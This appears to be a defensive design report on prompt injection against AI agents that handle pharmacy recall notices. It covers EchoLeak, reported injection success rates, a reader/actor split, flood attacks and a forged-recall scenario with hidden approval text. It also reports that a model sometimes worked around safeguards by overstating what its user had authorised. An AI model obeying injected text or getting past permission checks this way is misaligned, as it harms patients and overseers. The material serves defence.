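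EchoLeak, a well-known flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, became public in June 2025. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes it as a way to extract data with no interaction from the user. Security researchers discovered the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers had been affected. The attack came in an email that the victim didn't have to open. Copilot would normally read the email only while answering a later question to which it seemed relevant, whereas an agent that starts on every new email would read it immediately.

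In tests, most attacks on recent models now fail. The figures below are ones that the developers reported, as given by Cross, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and VentureBeat:

| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, instructions hidden in outside content | 2.9% | Cross |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, single attempts | 7.0% without safeguards, 2.1% with them | VentureBeat |
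| Claude Opus 4.8, general test, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, general test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The tests differ too much to rank the two companies' models. The test with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios also doesn't show that attacks never succeed. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes 5% of the time. Real attackers don't choose attacks at random, and they can change an attack after it fails, which is why the coding test used an attacker that adapts.

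At a success rate of 2.9%, the same email sent to 1,000 hospitals would take over about 29 agents on average. The actual number could be close to zero or 1,000, because agents that run the same model with similar instructions would probably all respond to the email the same way.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, but it also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. These results are consistent with OpenAI's acknowledgment in December 2025, reported by The Decoder, that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

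A model that resists injected commands can still be misled by false claims. For example, an email could falsely state that the chief pharmacist has already approved a purchase, without containing any command. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

Besides the classifier that blocks risky actions in Claude Code, Anthropic uses software to check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. In the coding test on Opus 4.8, safeguards stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Some of Fable 5.1's safeguards pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, so a different model may read the event. Anthropic's prompt-injection tests include this switch. Buyers should look for test results that include it, because the older model may be easier to manipulate.

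### Separating reading from acting

Anthropic notes that any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed to attack. The pharmacy can divide the work between two components so that the one that can act never receives the hostile text or its instructions.

The *reader* is a model with no tools and no access to the hospital's records. It receives the notice and fills in fixed fields for the notice number, the medicine, the batch numbers and whether the notice recalls stock, corrects an earlier recall or withdraws one. Ordinary software then checks the fields. For example, the medicine must be on a standard list, and a batch number can't be a paragraph long. The *actor* is an agent that can search the stock database and draft orders, but it receives only the checked fields. If the notice contains a hidden instruction to email the stock list to a stranger, there is no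 field for passing it to the actor.

Hostile text can still make the reader fill in the wrong medicine or record a recall as a withdrawal. The separation limits an attacker to false notices, which the pharmacy has to guard against anyway. It also makes the system less flexible. If a notice says that a batch is safe only when a nurse dilutes it, none of the fields will fit, so the reader needs an option to send the original to a person.

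A free-text field would weaken the separation between the reader and the actor. If the reader also writes a summary that the actor reads, an instruction can reach the actor through the summary. The pharmacist's briefing can include the summary as long as the software adds it after the actor has finished.

Alexander recommends short events partly because they leave less room for injected text, but the agent still receives any hostile text when it fetches the full content with a tool. Anything the actor fetches from outside, including the regulator's own page, should therefore go through the reader as well.

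According to Alexander's draft, receiving an event doesn't authorise an agent to act, so each tool call must still pass the usual permission checks. Software and account permissions have to enforce this, because a written instruction to the model isn't enough. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around safeguards or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It was trying to finish its user's task, but a model that has mistaken an attacker's request for the user's could do the same. Giving the actor an account that can't send orders would prevent it from sending them this way.

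### Floods

The pharmacy's standing instruction limits computing costs to $5 per notice but sets no limit on the total. If someone sends 200 fake notices overnight, the agent could spend $1,000. If it handles one notice at a time and each takes six minutes, a genuine recall at the end of the queue would wait 20 hours. The pharmacist would then need more than six hours to read the briefings at two minutes each.

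Alexander leaves a general mechanism for slowing senders out of the draft, arguing that sources such as email send few events and that the bottleneck is the model, which may need minutes to process a single event. This is reasonable for honest senders, but a hostile sender could keep a single agent fully occupied with just ten events an hour if each takes six minutes to process.

The draft leaves it to the client's software to keep a separate queue for each subscription and put urgent events first. The pharmacy could give the regulator's verified notices their own queue and budget, so that a flood of emails can't delay them. This depends on the check for forged senders, because an attacker who can pass as the regulator can fill the protected queue.

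Limiting how many events each sender can submit and merging similar events also help. A single briefing could tell the pharmacist that 200 unverified emails about contaminated medicines arrived overnight and list the medicines. But an attacker can use many addresses and have a language model word each message differently. Any limit strict enough to stop that may also hold back a genuine warning from an unfamiliar sender, so the software should store what it holds back for someone to review later.

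If a server accepts any webhook address, an attacker can also flood a third party with events by subscribing with that party's address. WebSub hubs prevent this by checking that the owner of the address asked for the subscription. Alexander left open whether event servers should do the same.

### A forged recall

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Sunday the pharmacy receives an email that appears to come from the regulator. The email, labelled notice 120, says that every batch of the hospital's main anaesthetic is contaminated. It tells hospitals to destroy their stock and buy replacements from a named supplier. Hidden text in the email says that the chief pharmacist has approved the purchase.

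The email prompts the monitor to check the regulator's page, where the latest notice is 119. The reader extracts the name of the medicine and the words "all batches", and leaves out the supposed approval because it has no field for one. The agent briefs the pharmacist on duty, says prominently that the regulator's page doesn't list the notice, and gives the regulator's emergency number from the hospital's own records. It shouldn't discard the email, because a regulator might send an urgent warning before updating its website.

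Now suppose the intruder has also broken into the regulator's website, so notice 120 appears there too. Every check on the sender passes, as it would have for the AP tweet. The pharmacist can telephone the manufacturer, but perhaps nobody will answer until morning. What she and the agent should do in the meantime depends on how much harm each action would do if the notice were false:

| Action | Harm if the notice is false | When to do it |
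|---|---|---|
| Search the stock and brief the pharmacist | A few minutes of her time | At once |
| Draft an order with an existing supplier | Almost none, because nobody has sent it | At once |
| Set the anaesthetic aside, still in the building | Possible delays to operations | At once, if the pharmacist agrees and there is an alternative |
| Send the order | Money spent on unneeded stock | After confirmation, or sooner if stock would run out |
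| Destroy the stock or return it | A shortage that the hospital can't quickly reverse | After confirmation |
| Warn patients or other hospitals | Alarm, and copies that look like confirmation | After confirmation |
| Pay a new supplier named in the notice | Money lost to the forger | Only after a separate check on the supplier |

Setting the anaesthetic aside can be right even when the notice is probably false. If leaving a contaminated medicine in use would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly setting aside a sound one, the threshold C/(B + C) is 1/101, so a chance of just over 1% that the notice is true is enough to justify setting the medicine aside. Destroying the stock protects patients no better than locking it in a cupboard, so there is no reason to destroy it before someone confirms the notice.

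A forged withdrawal of a recall can be more dangerous than a forged recall. If a forged notice 121 withdraws the antibiotic recall in notice 118, an agent that acts on it as quickly as it would on a recall could help put contaminated vials back on the wards. Waiting is the cautious choice for a withdrawal, so the recalled batches should stay locked away until the pharmacist has confirmed the withdrawal with the regulator or the manufacturer.
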